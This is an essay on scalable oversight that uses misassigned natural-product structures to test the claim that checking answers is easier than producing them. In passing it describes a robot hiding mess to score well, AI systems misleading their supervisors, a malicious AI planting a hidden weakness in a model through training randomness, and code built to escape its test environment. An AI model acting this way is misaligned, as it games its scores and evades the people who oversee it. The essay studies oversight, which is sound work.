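# When checking scientific answers is not easier than producing them: the evidence from misassigned molecular structures

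## Overseeing AI answers and determining molecular structures: the background

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge well unaided. Many proposed solutions assume that checking whether an answer is right takes less work than producing it. (Researchers in AI alignment usually call checking "verification" or "evaluation", and producing "generation".) There is good reason to believe this assumption for some kinds of problem, but it is less clear for scientific answers. Structure determination is a good place to look for evidence because chemists have been publishing the structures of molecules since the 19th century, and some of those structures later proved wrong.

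### Supervising work one could not have done

Developers train AI systems largely by scoring their outputs, so the training can only be as good as the scores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which introduced the term "scalable oversight", illustrates this problem with an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the developers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug then scores well, even though a close inspection would leave the owner dissatisfied.

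The robot's owner is competent but short of time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described a harder case, in which the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. Extra time does not help much then, because the supervisor may lack the knowledge to judge the answer. The system may also be trying to mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that oversight therefore has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

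Most proposals answer this by giving the overseer help from AI. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI systems they have already trained to help them evaluate the next, more capable one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems, and that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these protocols in production.

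*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposed recursive reward modelling, states as Assumption 2 that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." In plain reward modelling, a user rates outcomes, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI system trains to score well with that second model. The scheme needs the assumption because the user only has to recognise a good result, not know how to do the task. Leike and colleagues allow several readings of "easier", including less labour, fewer insights and lower computational complexity. They concede that a bare yes or no is hard to evaluate without answering the question oneself, but think the assumption holds once the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike later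 called the assumption "a very general principle" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

Theorists state this idea more precisely. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the AI computes something the human cannot and gives the answer with a certificate, which is extra information that lets the human confirm the answer quickly. The standard example is a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. Finding a setting of the variables that makes the formula true may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed setting, which serves as the certificate, takes one pass through the formula. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate that shows, in general, that no setting works.

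Scientific answers often contain a claim of this second, negative kind. A chemist who publishes a structure asserts that it fits the data and that no other structure does. The second assertion is a uniqueness claim, and it causes much of the difficulty with molecular structures.

### Why molecular structures make a useful test

A pure compound has one structure, so a proposed structure is either right or wrong. By contrast, two competent reviewers can disagree indefinitely about an essay, policy or research plan. Chemists also usually publish a single drawing showing every bond, which later work can prove wrong, sometimes many years afterwards. George (2025) reviews his own group's corrections in *Structure revision of meroterpenoid natural products enabled by biomimetic total synthesis* and calls incorrect assignments "still surprisingly common".

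Chemists have reason to determine structures correctly, because mistakes can be expensive. Chhetri, Lavoie and colleagues, in *Recent trends in the structural revision of natural products*, give the example of TIC10, a drug candidate active against many cancer cell lines. Its patent relied on a structure from a public US National Cancer Institute database. Scientists at Scripps, a research institute, proved that structure incorrect and filed their own patent on the correct one, and a legal dispute followed.

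Unlike most laboratory studies of oversight, the chemical record also includes errors made before anyone knew the right answer. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable AI model, and experts (or, in their simplified version, an answer key) grade the results. People with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These results are encouraging, but the design needs someone who already knows the answers. In the chemical record, specialists themselves often made the errors, and the right answer came later from a synthesis, a crystal structure or a better calculation.

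The chemists who proposed wrong structures mostly believed them, so the record of misassigned structures is evidence about catching honest errors. An AI system that set out to mislead its checkers could well be harder to catch.

### From an organism to a molecular formula

A natural product is a compound made by a living organism and isolated from it. Most are small for biological molecules, with less than about 2,000 times the mass of a hydrogen atom. *NP-MRD*, a paper on a database of natural product spectra, puts the number known at 400,000 or more. Chemists report around 1,600 new ones a year from marine organisms and microbes alone, according to *DeepSAT*.

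To study a new natural product, a chemist first isolates it. The chemist soaks the plant, sponge or fungal culture in solvent and then separates the extract by chromatography, in which different compounds travel at different speeds through a packed column. The aim is a pure sample, often a few milligrams or less.

The next step is mass spectrometry, which gives the molecules an electric charge and measures their mass very precisely. The precision is useful because most atomic masses are not whole numbers. On the scale where carbon weighs exactly 12, hydrogen weighs 1.0078 and oxygen 15.9949. A compound of formula C2H6O therefore weighs 46.0419 and one of formula CH2O2 weighs 46.0055. Both round to 46, so only a precise measurement can distinguish them.

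The formula also gives the total number of rings and double bonds. A molecule with *n* carbons, any number of oxygens, and no rings or double bonds has 2*n* + 2 hydrogens. Each ring or double bond reduces that number by two. With two carbons the maximum is six hydrogens, so C2H6O has no rings or double bonds. C30H48O3 has 14 fewer hydrogens than its maximum of 62, so it has a total of seven rings and double bonds.

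The formula does not specify the structure, which has two parts, constitution and configuration. The constitution is which atoms are bonded to which, and the configuration is how those atoms are arranged in space. A carbon atom bonded to four different groups can hold them in two arrangements that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Such an atom is the most common kind of stereocentre. Molecules with the same constitution but different configurations are called stereoisomers, and they can behave quite differently in a living body.

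### What the instruments report

Chemists determine both layers mainly by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms, and of the roughly one carbon atom in a hundred that is carbon-13, act like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field they absorb and re-emit radio waves at a frequency that depends slightly on the electrons around them. A signal's position on this frequency scale is its chemical shift, measured in parts per million (ppm). A hydrogen near an oxygen atom usually has a higher shift than one in the middle of a hydrocarbon chain. Atoms in equivalent positions share one signal, so the number of signals equals the number of distinct types of hydrogen or carbon, unless signals overlap. In a hydrogen spectrum, the area under each signal is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it.

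Signals also split, because hydrogens on neighbouring carbons affect one another through the bonds. A hydrogen with *n* equivalent neighbours typically appears as a cluster of *n* + 1 lines. The spacing of the lines, called the coupling constant, depends on the angle between the bonds and so gives some information about configuration.

Two-dimensional experiments, which were in general use by the end of the 1980s, plot one frequency against another. A spot on the plot links two atoms. Four of these experiments matter most for natural products.

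| Experiment | What a signal links | What the chemist gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| COSY | Two hydrogens, usually two or three bonds apart | Chains of neighbouring carbons that carry hydrogens |
| HSQC | A hydrogen and the carbon that holds it | A pairing of the hydrogen and carbon spectra |
| HMBC | A hydrogen and a carbon, usually two or three bonds apart | Links between fragments, including links through atoms with no hydrogens |
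| NOESY | Two hydrogens close together in space, whatever the bonds between them | Evidence on configuration and shape |

The last experiment uses the nuclear Overhauser effect (NOE), an exchange of magnetisation that weakens very quickly with distance and is rarely detectable beyond about five ångströms (a few bond lengths).

*Theoretical NMR correlations based Structure Discussion* observes that COSY and HSQC signals translate directly into connections between atoms. HMBC signals are ambiguous, because an ordinary HMBC spectrum does not distinguish a two-bond link from a three-bond one, and some signals come from atoms four bonds apart. HMBC is also the experiment chemists use to join the fragments into a whole molecule, so its ambiguity affects the step where a mistake changes the structure most.

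X-ray crystallography determines a structure from a crystal, in which billions of copies of the molecule sit in the same orientation in a regular lattice. X-rays scatter off the molecules' electrons into a pattern of spots, from which a computer calculates a map of where the electrons are. The chemist reads atomic positions off the map, which gives constitution and configuration together, though telling a molecule from its mirror image takes good data and sometimes fails. Chhetri and colleagues describe the technique as the gold standard of the field. However, many natural products do not form good enough crystals, or there is too little material to try. Two newer methods ease these limitations. Electron diffraction works on microscopic crystals, and "crystalline sponges" soak up a compound and hold its molecules in a regular arrangement.

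Total synthesis means building a molecule from simple starting materials by known reactions. To check a published structure, a chemist makes the compound as drawn and compares its spectra with those of the natural sample. If the spectra differ, the drawing is wrong.

### Two carbons

The method works best on cases like ethanol and dimethyl ether, which both have the formula C2H6O. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, boils at 78.5 °C. Dimethyl ether, which is used as a refrigerant, boils at −25 °C and is therefore a gas at room temperature. Mass spectrometry alone gives the same formula for both.

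The first step is to list the candidates. There are no rings or double bonds, carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one. The oxygen can sit between the two carbons or at the end of the chain, holding a hydrogen, and that exhausts the possibilities. As Doc Brown's *isomers of C2H6O*, a teaching page, confirms, no stereoisomers exist either. The list has two entries:

- Ethanol, CH3–CH2–OH, has three types of hydrogen, in the ratio 3:2:1.
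- Dimethyl ether, CH3–O–CH3, has six equivalent hydrogens.

A single hydrogen NMR spectrum is enough to distinguish ethanol from the ether, methoxymethane. Doc Brown's *The 1H NMR spectrum of ethanol* gives three signals, at 1.22 ppm for the CH3 hydrogens, 3.69 ppm for CH2 and 2.61 ppm for OH. The CH3 signal splits into three lines because there are two hydrogens on the next carbon, and the CH2 signal splits into four because there are three. The OH hydrogen normally takes no part in the splitting, and the position of its signal varies with conditions. The ether gives a single unsplit line, at 3.24 ppm in Doc Brown's *1H NMR spectrum of methoxymethane CH3OCH3*.

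Checking is trivially easy in this case, but only partly because the spectrum fits ethanol so well. The complete list of candidates has just two entries and the spectrum rules out the other one, so showing that ethanol is the only match takes no extra work.

### Thirty carbons and ten stereocentres

Betulinic acid, from birch bark, has the formula C30H48O3 and ten stereocentres, a fairly ordinary size for a natural product. Ursolic acid, from apple peel, and oleanolic acid, from olive leaves, have the same formula. All three have five rings, one carbon–carbon double bond and one carbon–oxygen double bond, but they differ in how the rings and side groups connect.

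The full list of candidates for that formula is too long to write out by hand. Even the simplest compounds with 30 carbons, the hydrocarbons C30H62, which have no oxygen, rings or double bonds, have more than four billion constitutions. A single constitution with ten stereocentres, each with two possible arrangements, can also have up to 2^10 = 1,024 stereoisomers differing in configuration. These form 512 mirror-image pairs. Mirror images give identical spectra in an ordinary solvent, so NMR can at best identify the pair. Finding which member of the pair the organism makes (the absolute configuration) takes a further experiment.

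The spectra get harder to interpret as the list gets longer. Most of the 48 hydrogens in betulinic acid give signals within a band less than two ppm wide, so the signals overlap and the separate clusters of lines seen in ethanol's spectrum blur together. Some expected HMBC signals do not appear. Flexible molecules are also difficult because the measured shifts and couplings are averages over all the shapes the molecule adopts.

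*Theoretical NMR correlations based Structure Discussion* points out that the difficulty of determining a structure depends more on the type of molecule than on its size. COSY and some HMBC data are usually enough to establish the constitution of saturated, hydrogen-rich compounds unambiguously. Fused ring systems with nitrogen or oxygen in the rings and few hydrogens are harder, because the experiments mostly start from a hydrogen and these molecules have long stretches without any. By that measure, betulinic acid is fairly easy, and a much smaller molecule can be harder.

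In practice, a chemist facing such data assembles fragments, draws on known compounds from related organisms, and arrives at one or a few structures that account for the signals, without going through every candidate. Chhetri and colleagues call this an inverse problem because the structure determines the spectra, and the chemist has to reason back from the spectra to the structure by discarding every alternative except the most logical. They warn that individual bias can enter, and that the result may then reflect the chemist's own view more than a critical test of all the hypotheses. The chemist cannot rule out an alternative that never occurred to anyone, and a reader who checks the published structure against the published signals may find nothing wrong.

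### How proposing a structure became cheap

Before about 1960, chemists had to determine a molecule's structure by degradation. They broke the compound down with reactions whose effects were well understood (ozone, for example, cuts carbon–carbon double bonds) until the pieces were small enough to identify by comparison with known substances. They then inferred how the pieces had fitted together. Each reaction consumed material, so the work needed large samples, commonly grams, and it could take years. Total synthesis then served as the final proof of the structure.

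Spectroscopy gradually reduced the material and time needed to determine a structure. In 1963, according to *Fungi*, a 2025 review of fungal chemistry, a single hydrogen NMR spectrum still took 20 to 30 milligrams of material, and chemists solved most structures by degradation and related reactions. Stronger magnets followed, then two-dimensional experiments, then probes with cooled electronics that cut the noise. Saurí (2026), in *The Evolving Landscape of NMR Structural Elucidation*, reports that modern instruments can collect full sets of two-dimensional spectra from micrograms of a compound in hours or less. He illustrates the tradeoff between sample size and time with carbon spectra of the hormone estradiol, which took one minute with 22 milligrams and four hours with about a hundredth of that amount. NMR also leaves the sample intact.

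In a 1991 remark that Chhetri and colleagues quote, Koji Nakanishi, a natural product chemist whose career spanned the change, compared finding a structure before the mid-1960s to detective work on a difficult case. He thought that since the mid-1980s it had in most cases become "rather routine". That was probably a little too optimistic. *Diagnostically analyzing 1H NMR spectra of sub-types in chaetoglobosins for dereplication* still describes interpreting the spectra as manual work that can take several months for a complex compound. But months with a few milligrams is much less than years with several grams, and these savings in time and material were mostly in producing a structure.

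The shift to spectroscopy also removed a check that used to be part of the work. A chemist who degraded a molecule and then rebuilt it had tested the answer by two largely separate routes before anyone else saw it. George notes that the new instruments diminished the role of total synthesis as the definitive proof of structure. If nobody synthesizes the compound or grows a crystal of it, a new structure is published on the evidence of the same spectra that were used to deduce it.

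## The argument that checking is cheaper, and the objections to it

Most readers of a chemistry journal accept structures they did not work out themselves, much as people rely on products and other people's work. Jan Leike, who was at OpenAI in 2022, based a general argument on this everyday reliance in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. OpenAI planned to have AI systems do much of the research on aligning later systems, while people concentrated on evaluating the results. The plan saves effort only if evaluating the research takes less work than doing it.

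### Leike's five domains

Leike thinks evaluation is easier than generation across many domains, and gives five:

- Formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems has solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.
- Sports and games. Spectators can tell who is ahead from the scoreboard or the pieces left on a chessboard, though few could play as well.
- Consumer products. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one.
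- Jobs. Employers spend far less time evaluating work than employees spend doing it. If the evaluations were worthless, companies that skipped them would be outcompeting the rest.
- Academic research. Reviewers spend hours on papers that took months to write.

Some of these examples support the argument better than others. In sport, the rules define what counts as winning, so a scoreboard can't be wrong in the way a proposed molecular structure can. Consumer products are closer to science, but Leike gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. They often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim. Testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take them and see how they feel, and low-quality products often flood the market.

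In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth predicts that anyone who researched a random household object in depth would usually find it bad in ways that the buyer had missed and would have paid to fix. One commenter reports mostly discovering clever features in popular products instead. But even if Wentworth is right, the buyer of a mediocre refrigerator has done much less work than someone who builds one, so checking can be easier than producing and still not be good enough.

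### What agreement between reviewers measures

Leike's only figures on the effort of checking come from peer review. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 hours (four reviews of three hours each). In an experiment at the conference, separate committees judged the same papers. They agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate, given how much less effort went into the reviews than into the papers.

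Some of the agreement would occur by chance, however. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is about the usual rate at such conferences. If both chose at random, they would both accept 1/16 of the papers and both reject 9/16, and so agree on 62.5%. The actual 77% is better, but not hugely so. If each committee did accept a quarter, the 23% of papers in dispute would split evenly, with each committee accepting 11.5% that the other rejected. Each would therefore have rejected nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The 94% figure is more impressive, if it means that a second committee nearly always accepted the papers that the first liked best.

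Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. They judge whether a paper is interesting, clear and plausible, and they rarely repeat the experiments. Two reviewers with similar training may well overlook the same mistake, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. To measure accuracy, someone would have to find out later which papers were correct. Leike is fairly careful about this, and claims only that the principle seems to hold for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

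### Leike's exceptions

Leike also names tasks for which the principle generally fails. Signing one's name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog or to hash it (reduce it to a short scrambled code), but very difficult to tell whether some scrambled data came from a picture of a dog, and cryptography depends on this difficulty.

Answers designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. In Leike's hypothetical example, a malicious AI system writes code for training another model and plants a hidden weakness in that model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A person who doesn't know this is possible will read the code and miss the flaw. A chemist checking a structure is in a similar position if a plausible alternative has never occurred to them, even though nobody is trying to deceive them.

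Finally, Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. Programmers normally test code by running it. If the code might be designed to escape its test environment, they have to review it before running it, and rewriting it from scratch could take less work than finding a hidden flaw.

Leike doesn't think these exceptions settle whether alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, and points out that if it weren't, people would have a problem even without AI. Someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a reason to want evaluation to be easier, but it isn't evidence that it is.

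### P, NP and short certificates

The formal part of Leike's case rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check within such a time.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. An employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups for that. But if a colleague supplies a list of 300 names, the employee only has to look up 44,850 pairs to check it.

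Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that solves a problem quickly can confirm a "yes" without a certificate. The conjecture is that some problems in NP are not in P, which means they can be checked quickly but not solved quickly. As of December 2026 nobody has proved it. Fortnow believes it but does not expect to live to see a proof, by people or AI.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives the general principle only limited support, because NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Wentworth made this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, arguing that people have noticed that checking is easier among problems that are easy to check, which is "rather a less impressive claim". The conjecture does not help us decide whether some other task, such as judging a research plan, belongs in that group.

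The definition also covers only "yes" answers. If no group of 300 mutual friends exists, the employee has no list to show, and most theorists believe that "no" answers do not, in general, have short certificates.

Even for problems in NP, the formal result can differ from how hard the problems are to solve in practice. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP, but only through an algorithm too slow to use. Alternatively, P might differ from NP while existing software handles all the cases people care about.

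### How large the gap is

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that a gap exists between finding and checking, but not how large it is. To address its size, theorists often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

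With *n* variables there are 2^*n* settings to try. Better algorithms existed, but their running times still had the form 2^(*cn*), with *c* below 1. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can bring *c* below some positive constant, so each extra variable multiplies the running time by at least some fixed factor. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the formula, so finding a setting that works would take exponentially longer than checking one.

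AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. An internal Anthropic model found the core of an algorithm on October 16 without human input. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the result, a running time whose exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result. Fortnow gives its running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as roughly 2 to the power of *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), ignoring constants and smaller factors. Proof-checking software has confirmed both refutations.

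The gap is therefore smaller than the hypothesis implied, but with the best known algorithms it is still very large. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero extremely slowly, and the running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of *n*. Nobody has proved that much faster algorithms are impossible. The practical gap has not changed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that would fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

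Other problems in NP are mostly unaffected. Fortnow's examples are the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) and subset sum (finding numbers on a list that add up to a target). One can translate both into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement. However, a good deal of theory relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems require exponential time. Those results have lost their support, though some may still be true for other reasons.

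The main lesson of the episode for oversight is that we shouldn't assume we know how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. The evidence for the size of that gap was that nobody had found a faster algorithm in decades of trying.

### Programs that halt, and the request to try again

Wentworth's main example is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, which is easier than checking whether a given program halts. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. For instance, a program might test whole numbers one by one and stop when it finds a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. Deciding whether that program halts means settling the conjecture.

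The first commenter under Wentworth's post accepts the example but questions its relevance. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can easily make a 12-inch pile. If the worker delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it will take very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall," but the customer can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives a baffling one can ask the programmer to try again. Another commenter would also require a proof that the program halts, and would send back any program whose proof was too hard to follow.

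This is a good reply when the producer is honest and the checker knows when they are confused. A further objection in the thread is that an adversary would not send borderline cases, but would look for answers that fool the checker, who then has no reason to ask again. The defender of the "try again" strategy responded that somebody else could point out the trick, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once pointed out. Leike also relies on this idea in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

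So the strategy depends on whether checkers can tell which answers to send back. A comment under Wentworth's 2024 post distinguishes outputs that leave the checker unsure from flawed outputs that the checker confidently accepts. Only the second kind is risky, and the commenter expects it to be rare with a good reviewer. Misassigned structures are evidence on how rare it is, because chemists and their reviewers found those structures convincing enough to publish.

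A checker also has fewer options with molecules than with programs. Any halting program satisfies the original request, so the programmer can switch to a simpler one. If a natural product's structure is hard to confirm, the chemist can't substitute an easier one, and the reviewer can only ask for more evidence, such as a crystal structure or a synthesis, however much work that takes.

### Three tasks that people call checking

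Part of the disagreement arises because people use "checking" for different tasks. If someone claims that 8,051 is the product of two primes and supplies 83 and 97, a checker needs only one multiplication and a quick test that both are prime. Without those factors, the checker has to look for them. The difference in work becomes enormous with much larger numbers, and a commenter under Wentworth's first post suggests this as a better example than the halting problem. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a number is the product of two large primes seems to require factoring it.

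The number 8,051 has only one set of prime factors, because it is a theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. Chemists have no comparable theorem guaranteeing that only one structure fits a given set of spectra.

| Task | With a logical formula | With a molecular structure |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer with a certificate | Confirm that a given setting makes the formula true | Confirm that a structure fits the spectra, using a table that matches each signal to an atom |
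| Checking a bare answer | Decide whether any setting makes the formula true, given only the claim that one does | Decide whether a structure fits the spectra, given only the drawing and the spectra |
| Checking a uniqueness claim | Confirm that no other setting makes the formula true | Confirm that no other structure fits the spectra |

The argument that checking is easier is strongest when an answer comes with a certificate. Even then, a check that is "quick" in the theorist's sense can take a person a lot of work. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a handwritten proof, then having nothing to say when an adviser asked for the intuition behind it. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusted the people who had presumably read them. Software can now check proofs written in a formal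 language, but the argument from a set of spectra to a structure isn't written in one.

Uniqueness claims are much harder to check, and already having the right answer saves very little of the work. Suppose a checker has one setting that makes a formula true and wants to know whether it is the only one. Any other solution must differ in at least one variable, so the checker can take each variable in turn, fix it to the opposite value, and search for a solution to what remains. With *n* variables this takes up to *n* searches, each potentially about as hard as the original problem. The new 3-SAT algorithms can also settle the question, because they count the solutions and a count of one proves uniqueness, but running them takes as much work as solving the problem from scratch.

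A chemist who publishes a molecular structure is claiming, explicitly or not, that it is the only one that fits the data. The table matching signals to atoms lets readers check that the proposed structure fits, but it provides no information about structures the chemist did not consider.

Some of Wentworth's readers doubt that complexity theory applies to practical questions. One commenter on the 2024 post argues that most real-world problems lie outside NP, including choosing the best refrigerator by one's own long-term values and judging whether a biology paper's main result is correct. A reader can look for signs of sloppy statistics or invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is true. Another commenter replies that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the theorists' sense, because nobody can describe a computation, even a slow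 one, that would solve it.

Structure determination is better defined than choosing a refrigerator. A chemist can at least describe a procedure, which is to list every structure with the right formula, predict the spectra of each and discard those that do not match. But the list may be far too long, and the predictions are imperfect. As with the biology paper, careful reading cannot always settle the question, because two different structures may have spectra too similar for the available data to distinguish them.

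### Cost at a stated reliability

Even for a single task, the effort required to check an answer depends on how many errors the check may miss. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's first post argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The reply is that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error meant a death sentence. That seems right, and it suggests that a fair comparison should hold producing and checking to the same standard.

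The cost of checking at a stated reliability is the least time, material and money a checker needs to reject a given share of wrong answers while rejecting no more than a given share of right ones. The definition includes both shares because a checker could otherwise catch every error at no cost by rejecting every answer.

The reliability of accepted answers depends on how many errors the check catches and how often the producer is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of answers are wrong, and a quick check catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. Of 1,000 answers, 50 wrong ones and 855 right ones pass, so about 5.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the check caught 99% of the errors, only one wrong answer would pass, and the figure would fall to about 0.1%. If half of all answers were wrong, more than a third of those that passed the quick check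 would be wrong.

How reliable a check must be depends on its use. The participant who defends delegation in that discussion thinks a meaningful chance of catching each fraud is enough to justify delegating work to AI. That may be true where errors are recoverable and the risk of being caught deters the producer. Such a chance is less reassuring for a published structure that other chemists will build on, since one wrong structure can waste years of work.

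It seems that checking should never take more work than producing, because a checker who can produce answers can redo the work and compare the results. Another commenter makes a formal version of this point about yes-or-no problems, where a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. The argument does not apply to Wentworth's halting programs, because many different programs are right answers and writing one does not help the checker judge another. It does apply to molecules, since two chemists who derive different structures for the same pure compound cannot both be right.

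But repeating the job is a reliable check only to the extent that the two attempts are independent. Two chemists who make unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong structure, so their agreement is strong evidence. If both work from the same spectra and misread the same ambiguous HMBC signal in the same way, however, they will agree on the same wrong structure. Catching that mistake takes a different kind of evidence, which need not take less work to get than the original structure did. It could take many times more, especially now that instruments have made the original work so easy. Knowing that checking never takes more work than repeating the job is even less useful in scalable oversight, because the supervisor often cannot do the job at all.

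### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, agrees with Leike that many tasks are easier to check than to do, but says this varies between tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives sudoku as an example of a task whose solution is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses take far longer to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

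Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reason is that training needs a score for each attempt. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
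5. The check can rank solutions, so that a better attempt earns a higher score.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Preparation, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or tests for a program, can make tasks easier to verify.

Such preparation has limits in coding. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for AI coding agents, verifying solutions has become harder than producing them. Every automatic check only approximates what the user wants, and training a model to pass the check makes the approximation worse.

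Structure determination meets Wei's conditions well for compounds whose structures chemists already know, because a computer can compare thousands of proposals with the known structure in seconds. A new compound has no known structure to compare against, so the only quick check is whether the proposed structure fits the spectra. That check can't distinguish the right structure from a wrong one that fits equally well.

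## How spectra allow a wrong structure, and how often one is published

Inferring a structure from spectra, the inverse problem that Chhetri and colleagues describe, is risky because several structures may match the same signals, at least within the accuracy of measurement and prediction. In *Synergistic Combination of NAPROC-13 and NMR 13C DFT Calculations*, Sánchez-Martínez, Morán-Pinzón and colleagues (2023) searched a database by chemical shift and found an extreme case, in which chemists had published nine different triterpenoid structures with the same set of carbon shifts. At most one of the nine could be right, and the paper revises all nine.

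In practice, most of the ambiguity enters when a chemist reads particular signals as facts about particular atoms.

### Two bonds, three bonds or more

Suppose a hydrogen on carbon 1 gives HMBC signals to two other carbons, X and Y, neither of which holds a hydrogen. If each signal spans two or three bonds, at least three arrangements are possible:

- X is bonded to carbon 1, and Y to X.
- Y is bonded to carbon 1, and X to Y.
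- X and Y are both bonded to carbon 1.

Signals from other hydrogens and the shifts of X and Y usually help eliminate some of these. But a real molecule has many such signals to interpret. Cleospinol A, a natural product with 20 carbons, has 55 HMBC signals. If each can span two or three bonds, there are nominally 2^55 ways to read them, though most of these readings are internally inconsistent or conflict with the rest of the data.

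Signals that cross four bonds or more, called non-standard correlations, add to the difficulty. Elyashberg and Williams (2021), in *ACD/Structure Elucidator*, report that 15 of cleospinol A's 76 HMBC and COSY signals are non-standard, some spanning six bonds. Such signals are often faint, but chemists cannot rely on faintness to recognise them. Elyashberg and Williams also describe a synthetic compound, C16H18NI, with nine non-standard HMBC signals, two of which crossed five bonds and were intense. The chemists who made it could not work out its structure from mass, infrared and several kinds of NMR spectra, and needed a more specialised NMR measurement.

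A non-standard correlation does more damage when a wrong structure accommodates it, because chemists then don't know they have a problem. Chemists published the first structure for dichomitol, a compound from a wood-rotting fungus, in 2004. Elyashberg, Tyagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Natural Product Structure Revision*, later ran the original data through a program that lists every structure consistent with a set of signals. When the program assumed that every HMBC signal spanned two or three bonds, it found only the published structure, which was wrong. When it allowed one signal to span more than three bonds, it found 28 structures, and the wrong one still matched the carbon shifts best. The right structure ranked first only when the program allowed two such signals.

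A careful chemist in 2004 could therefore have checked every candidate by hand and produced what appeared to be a proof that only one structure fit the data. The proof would have been valid, assuming that no signal crossed more than three bonds. In 2006 other chemists synthesized the published structure and got different spectra, and the correct structure followed in 2011.

### Meridane

No reading of the HMBC data could have revealed the mistake in meridane's proposed structure. Chemists extracted a mixture of related compounds from the leaves and stems of *Stevia lucida* and put it through a series of reactions. In the last reaction, acid rearranged the carbon skeleton. They proposed a structure for the product, meridane, that agreed with its NMR spectra and could form by a plausible reaction mechanism.

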